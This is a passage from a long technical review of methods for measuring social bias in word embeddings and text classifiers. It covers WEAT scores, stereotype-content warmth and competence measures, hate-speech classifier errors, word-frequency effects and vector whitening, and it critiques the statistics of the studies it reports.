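| Averaged word vectors | Adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
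| BERT | Separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

(BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In adversarial training, a second program tries to guess people's gender from the classifier's output, and the classifier learns to make this difficult.)

Separate cut-offs gave the same norm correlation as using no fairness method. Romanov and colleagues' penalty on names lowered the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.74. For word counts and averaged word vectors, adversarial training reduced the correlation most but left the largest gender gaps of any method tried. Someone choosing a method by the gender gap alone would therefore make the opposite choice from someone choosing by the norm correlation alone.

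To check whether the norm scorer measures norms, Cheng and colleagues compared the weights it implied for 600 words with American undergraduates' ratings of how feminine or masculine the words were, and found a correlation of 0.68. A harder problem is that some masculine words are also good evidence of an occupation. The word "computer" leans slightly masculine, but a classifier can legitimately use it to identify software engineers. The researchers therefore trained new scorers for each occupation using only words that were not unusually common in it, about 40% of the vocabulary.

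The last column of the table shows the effect of using separate cut-offs. The study describes the trends as the same, and much of the correlation does survive for the two older text models, but none is left for BERT. With 28 occupations, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.37 to be statistically significant, and only five of the 13 combinations of text model and fairness method tested still met that threshold with separate cut-offs. The evidence that women are penalised for departing from masculine norms is therefore good for simple classifiers and weak for BERT, which is the most modern model in the study but is now eight years old.

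The norm correlation also doesn't measure how large the problem is. It would be 1 if $r_c$ were −0.02 in a mostly male job, 0 in a balanced one and 0.02 in a mostly female one, and it would still be 1 if the three values were −0.6, 0 and 0.6. Only the individual $r_c$ values show whether women's chances depend much on how their biographies read.

### Reading warmth and competence from vectors

Names and norm scores describe individuals, so to compare whole groups, some researchers use the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and other psychologists proposed in 2002. The model says that people judge a group by its warmth (whether its intentions seem friendly) and its competence (whether it seems able to act on them). Many groups are stereotyped as high on one and low on the other. Surveys find that Americans tend to see elderly people as warm but not competent, and rich people as competent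 but cold. A test that used only pleasant and unpleasant words would not clearly separate warmth from competence.

Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, located the two dimensions in word embeddings. They started from psychologists' lists of words for warmth ("friendly", "sincere"), coldness ("cold", "dishonest"), competence ("smart", "confident") and incompetence ("stupid", "lazy"). They averaged the vectors for each group, and the four averages define a warm–cold line and a competent–incompetent line on which any other word can be placed. They tested this on 3,159 words that were not in the starting lists. The best set of vectors placed about 85% of them on the same side as a published word list did. With the Google News word2vec vectors, the figure for competence was only 73%.

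They then placed 24 groups on this map by averaging the vectors of words that crowd workers had given as stereotypes of each group, such as "polite" and "considerate" for gentlemen. Of these groups, 67% landed in the quarter that earlier surveys predicted. They did not use the vector of the group's own name, and they left out words such as "black" and "white" because racial bias in the embedding could distort the result. The 67% is evidence that people's descriptions of a group can be mapped sensibly, but it doesn't validate scores that come directly from the group's name.

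### Hate speech and the people who label it

Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, did use the group's own name. Their warmth score for a group word *s* is its average cosine similarity to a dictionary $D_w$ of 184 warmth words, in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia:

$$\text{Warmth}(s)=\frac{1}{|D_w|}\sum_{w\in D_w}\cos(s,w)$$

The competence score is calculated the same way, using 192 words. "Man" had the highest competence score, 0.22, and "elder" had the highest warmth score, 0.19. Unlike WEAT, the formula does not subtract the similarity to opposite words, so a word that is close to most other words will score high on both dimensions.

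The team first surveyed 857 American adults, who rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals, for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The team averaged the first three ratings to measure warmth and used the intelligence rating to measure competence. The same people then decided which of 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, were hate speech. The team had picked posts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

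Each additional point of competence on the eight-point scale went with 3% more hate labels for posts about the group. That adds up to about 23% between the lowest and highest ratings. Warmth had no detectable effect. Perhaps people are quicker to defend groups they respect. Participants also seemed to disagree with one another less about posts on groups they considered competent, with the odds of disagreement about 25% lower per point. (The printed formula for an individual's disagreement counts the people with whom that person agreed, so either the formula contains a slip or this result runs the other way.)

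The second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts, each labelled by at least three of 18 trained research assistants. It took its stereotypes from the word vectors. Posts that mentioned groups with higher competence scores were less likely to be labelled hate speech by a majority of assistants, the opposite of what the survey had found. The assistants also disagreed less about these posts. Davani and colleagues suggest that the assistants' training had made them alert to groups that are frequent targets. The mix of posts is an equally plausible reason. The survey had seven posts for every group, while the corpus contains whatever people wrote on Gab, and they may have written more hateful posts about groups with low competence scores.

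In the third study, the team examined classifiers' errors. They trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus: BERT, a similar language model called RoBERTa, and a support vector machine, an older method that here used only weighted word counts. They repeated the training 100 times, each time holding back a different fifth of the posts for testing. None was good at the task. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful posts found with the share of flagged posts that are hateful, were 48%, 48% and 35%.

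Most of the variation between groups was in false positives, which are harmless posts that a classifier labels as hate speech. BERT's false positive ratio was 1.00 for posts that mentioned "bisexual" and 0.03 for posts that mentioned "Buddhist". In all three classifiers, the ratio was lower for groups with higher warmth and competence scores. A one-point rise in competence was associated with 20% fewer false positives for BERT, 14% for RoBERTa and 9% for the support vector machine.

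The results for false negatives, hateful posts that a classifier misses, were not consistent across classifiers. BERT and the support vector machine missed more of these posts when the group had a low competence score, but RoBERTa missed slightly fewer. An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), tested only BERT and reported that both types of error were more common for groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent. The results from the added classifiers support only the earlier finding about false positives.

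It's hard to tell how large even that effect is, because Davani and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled the competence scores before entering them. The highest score was 0.22, so two groups are unlikely to differ by close to a full point of cosine similarity. If the team used the raw scores, a realistic difference of 0.1 would go with only about 2% fewer false positives for BERT. If they first rescaled the scores so that one point means one standard deviation, the 20% is a substantial effect.

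The small number of groups also limits the evidence. The analysis covers 100 rounds of 5,533 predictions, but each group word has only one warmth score and one competence score, and there are only about 66 group words. This estimate comes from dividing the total appearances of group words in the test data by the average per word, 2,285. The total is about 151,000, because the corpus has 7,550 mentions of groups and each should appear in the test data in about 20 of the 100 rounds. Some of the words also overlap in meaning, such as "gay" and "homosexual". A few unusual groups could therefore account for the result, and p-values below 0.001 overstate the evidence if the calculation treats every prediction as independent.

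The support vector machine doesn't use word vectors, but its false positives still followed the warmth and competence scores, so it can't have picked up the stereotypes from an embedding. It might have picked them up from the assistants' labels, or it may have learned to treat a word such as "bisexual" as a sign of hate speech because so many of the posts containing it were hateful. In either case, the scores from Wikipedia would predict the errors without having caused them. The scores could still be useful for choosing which groups to test first.

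### Changing warmth and competence inside a model

If warmth and competence underlie many stereotypes, removing them from a model might reduce bias against many groups at once. Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues tried this on static word embeddings in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022), using 15 pairs of opposites per dimension, such as "sociable" and "unsociable". They ranked professions by closeness to each of two contrasting groups and compared the rankings, where a rank correlation of 1 means the same order. With their best method, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 for gender, from 0.69 to 0.96 for race and from 0.30 to 0.95 for age. Word pairs made specifically for each group did only slightly better. The team measured only associations and did not test any decisions.

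In October 2026, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, carried a version of the idea over to a classifier. They used 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and LegalBERT, a 2020 variant of BERT trained on legal text, to predict which articles of the human rights convention an applicant claimed the state had violated. During training they added a penalty for each pair of opposites $w^+$ and $w^-$:

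$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(w^+,w^-)+0.5\big)$$

A pair of opposites with a cosine of 0.3 adds 0.8 to the penalty, and a pair at −0.5 or below adds nothing, so the model learns to push opposites apart. There were 38 pairs, 19 for each dimension.

Fairness did not improve. The main measure was the difference between groups in how often the model predicted a violation, averaged over the seven articles with enough cases. Across five training runs, this difference went from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. The team had decided beforehand that only a reduction of at least 0.05 would count as meaningful. A second measure, based on errors, improved for gender and worsened for ethnicity.

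The team also repeated the experiment with the same words paired at random, so that the pairs no longer expressed warmth or competence, and fairness again stayed about the same. However, both versions of the penalty made explanations of the model's predictions less faithful. When the team kept only the 5% of each text that an explanation method ranked as most important, the model's answer moved further from the original than it had without the penalty. This side effect evidently came from pushing words apart, regardless of their meaning.

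The null result doesn't contradict the pattern in the hate speech classifiers. The penalty separates "smart" from "stupid" but does not act on links between either word and a group such as Roma or refugees, and El Kacemi and colleagues did not calculate warmth or competence scores for groups. They also call their group labels an imperfect proxy. A case counted as involving gender if it contained any of 40 keywords, which put 931 of the 1,000 test cases in one group and only 69 in the other. The ethnicity split was less extreme, at 136 to 864, but a judgment can mention refugees without the applicant being one. The test could therefore have missed a real change in fairness towards applicants.

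### Which errors do harm?

A true positive rate gap counts all missed surgeons equally, whatever the classifier called them instead. De-Arteaga and colleagues changed female pronouns to male ones and looked at the women whose occupation the simple classifier recognised only after the change. With the original pronouns, it had labelled 14.7% of the rappers in this group as models, and 4.8% of the surgeons as professors and 3.8% as physicians. Calling a rapper a model fits a stereotype about women in a way that calling a surgeon a professor does not. Counting stereotypical errors as worse seems natural, but it requires knowing which associations people regard as stereotypes and which errors hurt them.

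Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 Americans whether objects in a standard image collection were stereotypically associated with men or women. Only 13 of the 80 objects, including handbags and trucks, seemed stereotypical to most participants who saw them. Nobody chose keyboards, which earlier researchers had used as an example of a male stereotype. People therefore often don't recognise a statistical link between a group and an object as a stereotype. These experiments concern image search, so the results may not carry over to text.

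The researchers then showed 600 people a page of image search results that contained errors. Some saw women wrongly returned in a search for ovens, others saw men in the same search, and others saw women in a search for bowls. The errors that fitted the stereotype had no statistically significant effect on participants' beliefs about women, their attitudes or the way they labelled new pictures. This is weak evidence that such errors are harmless, because the exposure was brief and any effect might build up over years.

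In a separate experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype about one point higher than neutral errors, while men's ratings hardly differed. With a larger set of objects and 300 people, men did react, but more strongly to errors that went against a stereotype. The reaction was strongest for things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man.

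An auditor who weighted errors by how much people dislike them would therefore give more weight to mistakes that associate men with feminine things. Wang and colleagues argue against this because the dislike may come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people. They recommend asking who objects to an error, and why, before deciding how much it should count.

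## Does the score reflect meaning, or geometry and word frequency?

Association scores can help explain a classifier's errors only if they measure how people use words, but other things affect the scores too. WEAT's formula discards the size of the differences it compares. Word vectors encode how common each word is, regardless of its meaning. In many language models, the vectors also point in similar directions, which makes unrelated words look similar.

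### Large scores from small differences

Dividing every *s* value in the flowers and insects example by 100 left *d* at 1.92, because the gap between the two sets and the spread of the words shrank by the same factor. In real data, too, a high score can come from a tiny gap. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, calculated the average cosine similarities behind the ten standard tests, using the same GloVe vectors as the *Science* paper. Mathematics words had an average similarity of 0.10 to the male terms and 0.09 to the female terms. For arts words the averages were 0.23 and 0.24. The gap between the two sets is therefore only

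$$(0.10-0.09)-(0.23-0.24)=0.02$$

although *d* is 1.05. Individual pairs of words in this test vary much more than that, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.09.

A small gap in similarity can still be harmful, because a program that ranks words by similarity uses only their order. But *d* alone can't show whether two groups' vectors differ enough to affect a program that uses the similarity values themselves.

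Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, tested the extreme case of one word in each target set. With no variation within the sets, *d* is always 2 or −2. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but less male when they were "man" and "woman". The differences in association were 0.021 and 0.071, but *d* had its maximum size both times.

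They also reported p-values of zero for these results, but including the real split in the count would give 0.5. The standard tests have at least six words in each target set, so the example is more a warning about the formula than evidence against published scores.

### When zero does not mean unbiased

In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for any score used to compare models. The score's highest and lowest possible values should be the same in every model, and it should be zero only if every target word is equally close to both attribute sets.

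They proved that *d* meets the requirement about range, since it can always reach 2 and −2. It fails the requirement about zero. Suppose the X words are "nurse" and "engineer" and the Y words are "midwife" and "mechanic". If "nurse" and "midwife" have an *s* of 0.10 and the other two have −0.10, both sets average zero, so *d* is zero, although each word leans towards one gender or the other. If all four leaned towards men by the same amount, *d* would be zero divided by zero.

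Whether this is a fault depends on how the score is used. WEAT tests whether two sets of words differ, and in the example they don't. But a *d* of zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, or that an attempt to remove bias has worked.

The single-word value *s* has the opposite problem. It is zero only when a word is equally close on average to both attribute sets, but its maximum varies between models. That maximum is the distance between the average A vector and the average B vector, after scaling every vector to length 1. Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 to 5.206 for gender terms in ten models. Averages of length-1 vectors can't be more than 2 apart, so the highest figure must come from unscaled vectors, and others may too. The proof doesn't depend on these figures.

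They also ran the test on stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. With a shorter list of jobs, the two groups of titles were further apart, yet *d* was lower than with the longer list. They conclude that WEAT can confirm that an association exists but can't measure its strength.

### The patterns behind one number

Different associations can also produce the same *d*. ML-EAT, the multilevel test that Wolfe and colleagues proposed, therefore reports three levels of detail. The first is the ordinary *d*. The second applies the WEFAT formula to each target set separately, using the set's average similarity to each attribute word in place of a single word's similarity. A permutation test that reshuffles the attribute words gives a p-value. The third level lists the four average similarities between the two target sets and the two attribute sets. Each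 target set can lean towards A, towards B or towards neither, so there are nine possible patterns.

The table shows the results for eight of the standard tests. The gaps are approximate because they are calculated from similarities rounded to two decimals. An asterisk marks a separate score that is statistically significant.

| Test (X / Y, A / B) | *d* | Gap | X alone | Y alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
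| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53 | 0.10 | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| 64 European / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Men's / women's names, career / family | 1.81 | 0.16 | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics / arts, male / female | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| Science / arts, male / female | 1.23 | 0.04 | 0.83* | −0.05 |
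| Mental / physical diseases, temporary / permanent | 1.38 | 0.09 | −0.65 | −1.20* |
| Young / old people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | 0.04 | 1.09* | 0.94* |

Only the tests of flowers and insects and of instruments and weapons show the pattern most readers would infer from a high score, that X goes with A and Y goes with B. The names of young and old people lean towards pleasant words, the young names slightly more. Women's names lean strongly towards family words, but men's names have no clear link with careers. African American names have similarities between −0.01 and 0.00 to both the pleasant and the unpleasant words, so they are not close to unpleasantness in any ordinary sense. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too few mentions of these names.

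The separate scores can also change how a historical trend is interpreted. In vectors trained on books from successive decades, *d* for mathematics and arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. Until the 1930s, arts words had nearly always leaned significantly towards the female terms. In the 1990s, the separate scores were only 0.38 for mathematics and −0.18 for arts, and neither was significant, so the rise in *d* does not by itself show that an old stereotype had returned.

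If the pleasant words are closer than the unpleasant ones to almost every word in the vocabulary, separate scores for the two groups will make both sets of names appear pleasant. The ordinary *d* partly avoids this problem by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The p-values also need care because some attribute lists have only seven or eight words, so a real association can easily miss the significance threshold.

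### Common words and rare words

One reason a list of words might be close to almost everything is that its words are common. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that word frequency can create an association absent from the text. In word2vec and GloVe, the dot product *u*·*v* of two words' vectors roughly reflects how often the words occur together. A gender-neutral word should therefore have the same dot product with "he" as with "she". But cosine similarity divides this product by the vectors' lengths, and common words tend to have longer vectors.

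Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 2, and its dot product with the vectors for "he" and "she" is 4 in both cases. If the "he" vector has length 4 and the "she" vector has length 3, the cosines are 4/(2 × 4) = 0.50 for "he" and 4/(2 × 3) = 0.67 for "she". The word appears to lean female only because "she" is rarer and so has a shorter vector.

The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the word counts perfectly, which real vectors never do. Ethayarajh and colleagues also expected little trouble with gender, because the two words in pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most text. But the pronouns differ widely in English Wikipedia, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, according to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023).

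To find out how much this matters, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so no word could have a real association with either gender. They trained new vectors on five shuffled copies and averaged the gender scores. Words that occurred more than about 10,000 times leaned strongly male on average, in both word2vec and GloVe. In GloVe, rare words leaned female. Vectors trained on the unshuffled text had shown similar patterns.

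This is more complicated than the example with vector lengths, in which every neutral word leans towards the rarer pronoun. Training evidently gives frequent words some other shared property. The count-based measure, the difference in pointwise mutual information, showed a slight male lean at all frequencies and no clear trend with frequency.

Shuffled text is an extreme case, because only word frequency is left to learn. A companion study by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, kept the text in order and deleted random sentences containing "he". When only about 10,000 mentions of "he" remained, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess" in GloVe, and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". Scores for "African" against "European" and "rich" against "poor" shifted similarly. In word2vec, the gender scores changed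 mainly for very common words.

By then "she" was about 330 times as common as "he", while in the full text "he" is only 3.4 times as common as "she". Reversals this large are therefore unlikely in ordinary studies. The experiment also used only one word on each side, and longer lists might weaken the effect.

A full WEAT cancels some of the error. If the X words are as common as the Y words, frequency shifts both averages by about the same amount, so the difference between them stays about the same. If the A words are as common as the B words, frequency shifts the averages little. The risk of error is greatest when both pairs of lists are unbalanced. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training to balance them. Some researchers at least check the frequencies of the target words. *A historical evaluation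 of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* found that native groups' names were closer to words for disgust than other groups' names were, and reports that the two sets of names had similar frequencies.

### Names on Twitter

In the race tests, both pairs of lists can be unbalanced in word frequency. Positive words are more common than negative ones in ordinary language, and typically Black names are rare in places where few Black people live. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, studied the effects of these imbalances using 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas.

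Most areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from nothing. The team therefore trained word2vec on a mixture of tweets from every area and then continued the training separately with 500,000 tweets from each one. They calculated a WEAT score for each area from the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words of the original tests, and averaged it over five repetitions. A high score is supposed to indicate anti-Black bias. They then compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes and inequality. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which equal correlations when there are no controls:

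| Measure | No controls | Social and regional controls | Control for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Areas whose tweets scored as more anti-Black had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation, so three of the five relationships are the opposite of what would be expected. Every coefficient in the first two columns of results is nonetheless statistically significant, and the social and regional controls include poverty, education and population density. An ordinary analysis would therefore have found a robust link between language and prejudice.

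Once the team controlled for how often Black names appeared, as a share of all mentions of the test's names, none of the coefficients was significant. Their explanation is that training places rare words near other rare words, which are more often unpleasant. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare and end up near unpleasant words, even if people there write about Black people with no more hostility than people elsewhere. The share of Black residents accounts for more than half of the variation in name frequency and is also related to many of the attitudes, which is enough to produce a correlation.

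The evidence is strong for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It is weaker for segregation, where the control for names reduced the coefficient no more than the social and regional controls did. Van Loon and colleagues also tested only word2vec. Still, for most of these measures, the WEAT score added little or nothing to a count of names.

### Associations that grow in training

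Even with balanced frequencies, a score can be stronger in the vectors than in the text. To compare the two, Ethayarajh and colleagues devised a replacement for WEAT's *s* called the relational inner product association. For a pair of words such as "man" (*x*) and "woman" (*y*), it is

$$\beta(w)=\frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{\|x-y\|}$$

This avoids dividing by the separate lengths of *x* and *y*. If the vectors reproduced the word counts perfectly, β would be proportional to log [P(*w* | *x*) / P(*w* | *y*)], the logarithm of the representativeness ratio in the text. Any difference between the measured β and this value comes from training.

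Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated the strength of words' gender associations in Wikipedia text and in word2vec vectors trained on it, averaging over ten gender pairs and ignoring the direction of each association. For 200 randomly chosen, presumably neutral words, the average strength was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. "Nurse" went from 0.190 to 1.047 towards the female side, though "doctor" became less gendered. The researchers had to estimate the constants that put the two figures on one scale, but a wrong estimate would have affected the neutral words too.

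They attribute the growth to the fact that vectors also reflect shared neighbours. The growth is therefore not pure noise, since these indirect links exist in the text. But someone using an embedding to measure how strongly a newspaper links nursing with women may get a higher figure than direct counts would give.

β has no p-value, for a reason that also applies to WEAT. Whether an association is a fluke depends on how often the words occurred together, and the vectors don't record this. WEAT's p-value would be the same whether the text mentioned a name 50 times or 50,000 times, if the vectors were the same.

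### Vectors that all point the same way

Word frequency is one of several things that give unrelated words' vectors a common direction, an effect called anisotropy. Ono and colleagues measured it in seven models by comparing 2,000 random vectors from each. The average similarity would be close to zero if the vectors spread evenly in all directions. It was 0.06 for word2vec and 0.19 for GloVe, but 0.82 for BERT, 0.95 for RoBERTa and 0.997 for the smallest version of GPT-2.

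When all the vectors share a direction, every similarity rises by a similar amount, and WEAT's subtractions remove much of the increase. The remaining differences are tiny, and a few directions in which the vectors vary a lot can dominate them. In the smallest GPT-2, Wolfe and colleagues found average similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 for every combination of lists, and the flowers and insects test gave a *d* of only 0.42. In the largest GPT-2, the similarities ranged from 0.18 to 0.49, and the same test gave 1.65.

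Ono and colleagues tried to repair the crowded models by "whitening" the vectors before running WEAT. Whitening subtracts the average vector from every vector, then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how the directions vary together.

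Suppose a two-dimensional embedding contains four words at (14, 1), (14, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1). The cosine similarity of the first two is 0.99, although their second numbers have opposite signs. The average of all four vectors is (10, 0), and subtracting it moves the first two to (4, 1) and (4, −1), with a similarity of 0.88. The first number still dominates the similarity because its standard deviation is 4, while that of the second is 1. Dividing each number by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a similarity of zero. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers that vary together, so the program first has to find the directions in which they vary independently. Ono and colleagues chose a version of whitening called ZCA, which changes the original vectors as little as possible.

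### What changed after whitening

Whitening brought the average similarity of random vectors down to between 0.001 and 0.04 in all seven models. The team then compared the ten standard tests before and after. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance, 10 gained it and 48 stayed on the same side of the threshold. These are some of the largest changes:

| Model | Test | *d* before | *d* after |
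|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 64 European / African American names | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| word2vec | The same names | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| BERT | The same names | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| word2vec | Mathematics / arts | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | Flowers / insects | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| GPT-2 | Instruments / weapons | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mental / physical diseases | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| RoBERTa with contrastive training | Instruments / weapons | 1.47 | 0.15 |

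(Contrastive training pushes the vectors of different sentences apart.)

Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from the race tests. Ono and colleagues don't offer a firm explanation, but word frequency is a plausible one. Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions of greatest variation in word2vec vectors closely follow word frequency, and whitening shrinks the directions of greatest variation. If rare names had seemed unpleasant partly because they were rare, whitening should lower their scores. Neither study tested this. The race associations didn't disappear everywhere. With the 32 names from the résumé experiment, GloVe's score fell from 1.32 to 0.81 but remained significant, and in the contrastive RoBERTa all three race scores rose.

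The totals are less exact than they look. Tests 4 and 5 use the same people's names but different attribute words, and their scores differed in the original study. In Ono and colleagues' results, the two tests' scores are identical to two decimals for both GloVe and word2vec, before and after whitening. The most likely explanation is that the team used the same attribute words for both tests. If so, some of the 70 results are near-duplicates, including four of the 12 that lost significance. Counting results that cross a threshold can also make small changes look important. In the contrastive BERT, the score for the 64 names fell only from 0.50 to 0.32, but it is counted among the results that lost significance.

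### Is the whitened score more accurate?

Ono and colleagues' best evidence for whitening comes from benchmarks that compare cosine similarities with people's ratings of word similarity. Whitening raised GPT-2's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. BERT and RoBERTa also improved on both. GPT-2's original similarities therefore contained little usable information about meaning, and WEAT scores calculated from them are unreliable.

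The case is weaker for other models. Word2vec's vectors were hardly crowded before whitening, yet three of its ten results lost significance. RoBERTa's were among the most crowded, but only one of its results changed status. Whitening also significantly lowered the scores of four of the seven models on a sentence-similarity benchmark. The drop was largest for BERT, whose correlation with human ratings fell from 0.63 to 0.58, and for its contrastive version, which fell from 0.84 to 0.79. Ono and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia text they used to estimate the whitening may not match the contrastive models' training data.

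They also argue that whitening must have uncovered real associations in GPT-2, because it restored the preference for instruments over weapons that people reliably show. By the same reasoning, whitening must have damaged the contrastive RoBERTa, where the score for instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15. Whitening therefore can't by itself show which race or gender scores are right.

Whitening also requires choices. For GloVe and word2vec, Ono and colleagues estimated the average and the covariance from a sample of the vocabulary, in which a rare word counts as much as "the". *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights each word by how often it occurs. In two comparisons on sentence tasks, this raised the score from 52.2 to 66.9 and from 56.0 to 66.5. The two methods produce different spaces, so they could also produce different WEAT scores. For BERT and the other transformer models, Ono and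 colleagues estimated the whitening from whole sentences but tested vectors for single words, averaged over up to 20 sentences. The test words may therefore not be evenly spread after whitening. They acknowledge that another reference text might give other results, and that they did not vary a constant that keeps the calculation stable.

All seven models date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the models in use today. The difference between the smallest and largest GPT-2 suggests even models from one family can need quite different treatment.

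Even if whitening improves a model's results on word-similarity benchmarks, it may not make the model a better measure of stereotypes. A model can score well by placing "car" near "automobile" even if "nurse" is the wrong distance from "she". Researchers could check this more directly by comparing occupation scores with women's share of each job, with and without whitening. If whitening removes distortion, the correlation should rise, at least in the crowded models. This would test only how well the scores match the facts about jobs. Scores for pleasantness and race would need a different standard, such as readers' judgments of the text. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting the original and whitened scores side by side, which at least shows when a conclusion depends on whitening.

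## How much does the result depend on the words, sentences and documents chosen?

Whitening is one of many choices that affect a score. The tester also has to choose the words, the training text and, for newer models, the sentences to put the words in. A measurement is reliable if another tester who makes equally reasonable choices gets about the same answer. A reliable score can still be wrong, just as bathroom scales can consistently add two kilograms. But if the score changes with every tester, there is no way to tell which result to believe.

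### Where the word lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias in text. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed lists from psychology or another social science. Five teams picked words by hand, and two asked crowd workers.

Some lists already contain what the researcher wants to measure. One list for domestic work includes "mom", so a test of whether text links domestic work with women is partly circular. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". The problem is subtler with the standard unpleasant words, which include "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". A newspaper that often reports on poverty in Black neighbourhoods could bring Black names closer to these words without printing anything hostile.

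Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of list matters by training word2vec vectors on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history books and biographies. They then measured how close six published lists of words for women were to the average of the unpleasant words. The two genres scored about the same with some lists and clearly differently with others, so the choice of list could change the conclusion about which genre portrays women more negatively. Part of this variation arises because the lists differ in meaning. One contains "sister", "girl" and "daughter", while another contains "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", which are more stereotypes about women than words for them.

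They also checked whether the vectors separate the two lists of words being compared. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the line between the two lists and measured the distance between the lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. The career and family words scored 0.93. Two published lists of Black and White surnames, which both contain Harris and Robinson, scored only 0.05.

### One pair of words at a time

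Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupations in the Google News vectors using WEAT's *s* with one word in each attribute list, the smallest possible size. They repeated this with ten gender pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and gal–guy. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned towards the same gender with all ten pairs. Agreement between the pairs on direction was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

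The form of the word mattered too. With the pair she–he, "surgeon" scored as male and "surgeons" as female. For words with a known gender, such as "lioness" and "rooster", average agreement between the scores and the correct gender was only 0.42.

Changing the pair moved an occupation's score by at least one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary in 69% of cases. The size of these shifts matters because an occupation close to neutral can change direction after a tiny one, so the reversals alone might be harmless. The shifts are understandable because the pairs define different directions. Subtracting one word of each pair from the other gives ten directions, and the average cosine between them was 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. If words pointed in random directions, a third of them (60/180) would fall on the opposite side of neutral when one direction was replaced by another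 60 degrees away.

Zhang and colleagues also reinterpret the well-known analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". "Man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so the step from one to the other is small, and the answer to any such analogy will be close to the starting word. For "man is to apple as woman is to what?", the program returns "apples". They conclude that it returned "homemaker" because that word's vector happens to be similar to the vector for "computer programmer" (0.50), not because of gender bias. This similarity explains why the answer was somewhere near "computer programmer", but other words were presumably nearer, so the step from "man" to "woman" may still have helped to select "homemaker".

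### Longer lists and repeated training

A real WEAT averages over several words, which should cancel some of this instability. Psychologists measure how well the items on a questionnaire agree with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For *n* items whose scores have an average correlation of *r*, it is approximately

$$\alpha=\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

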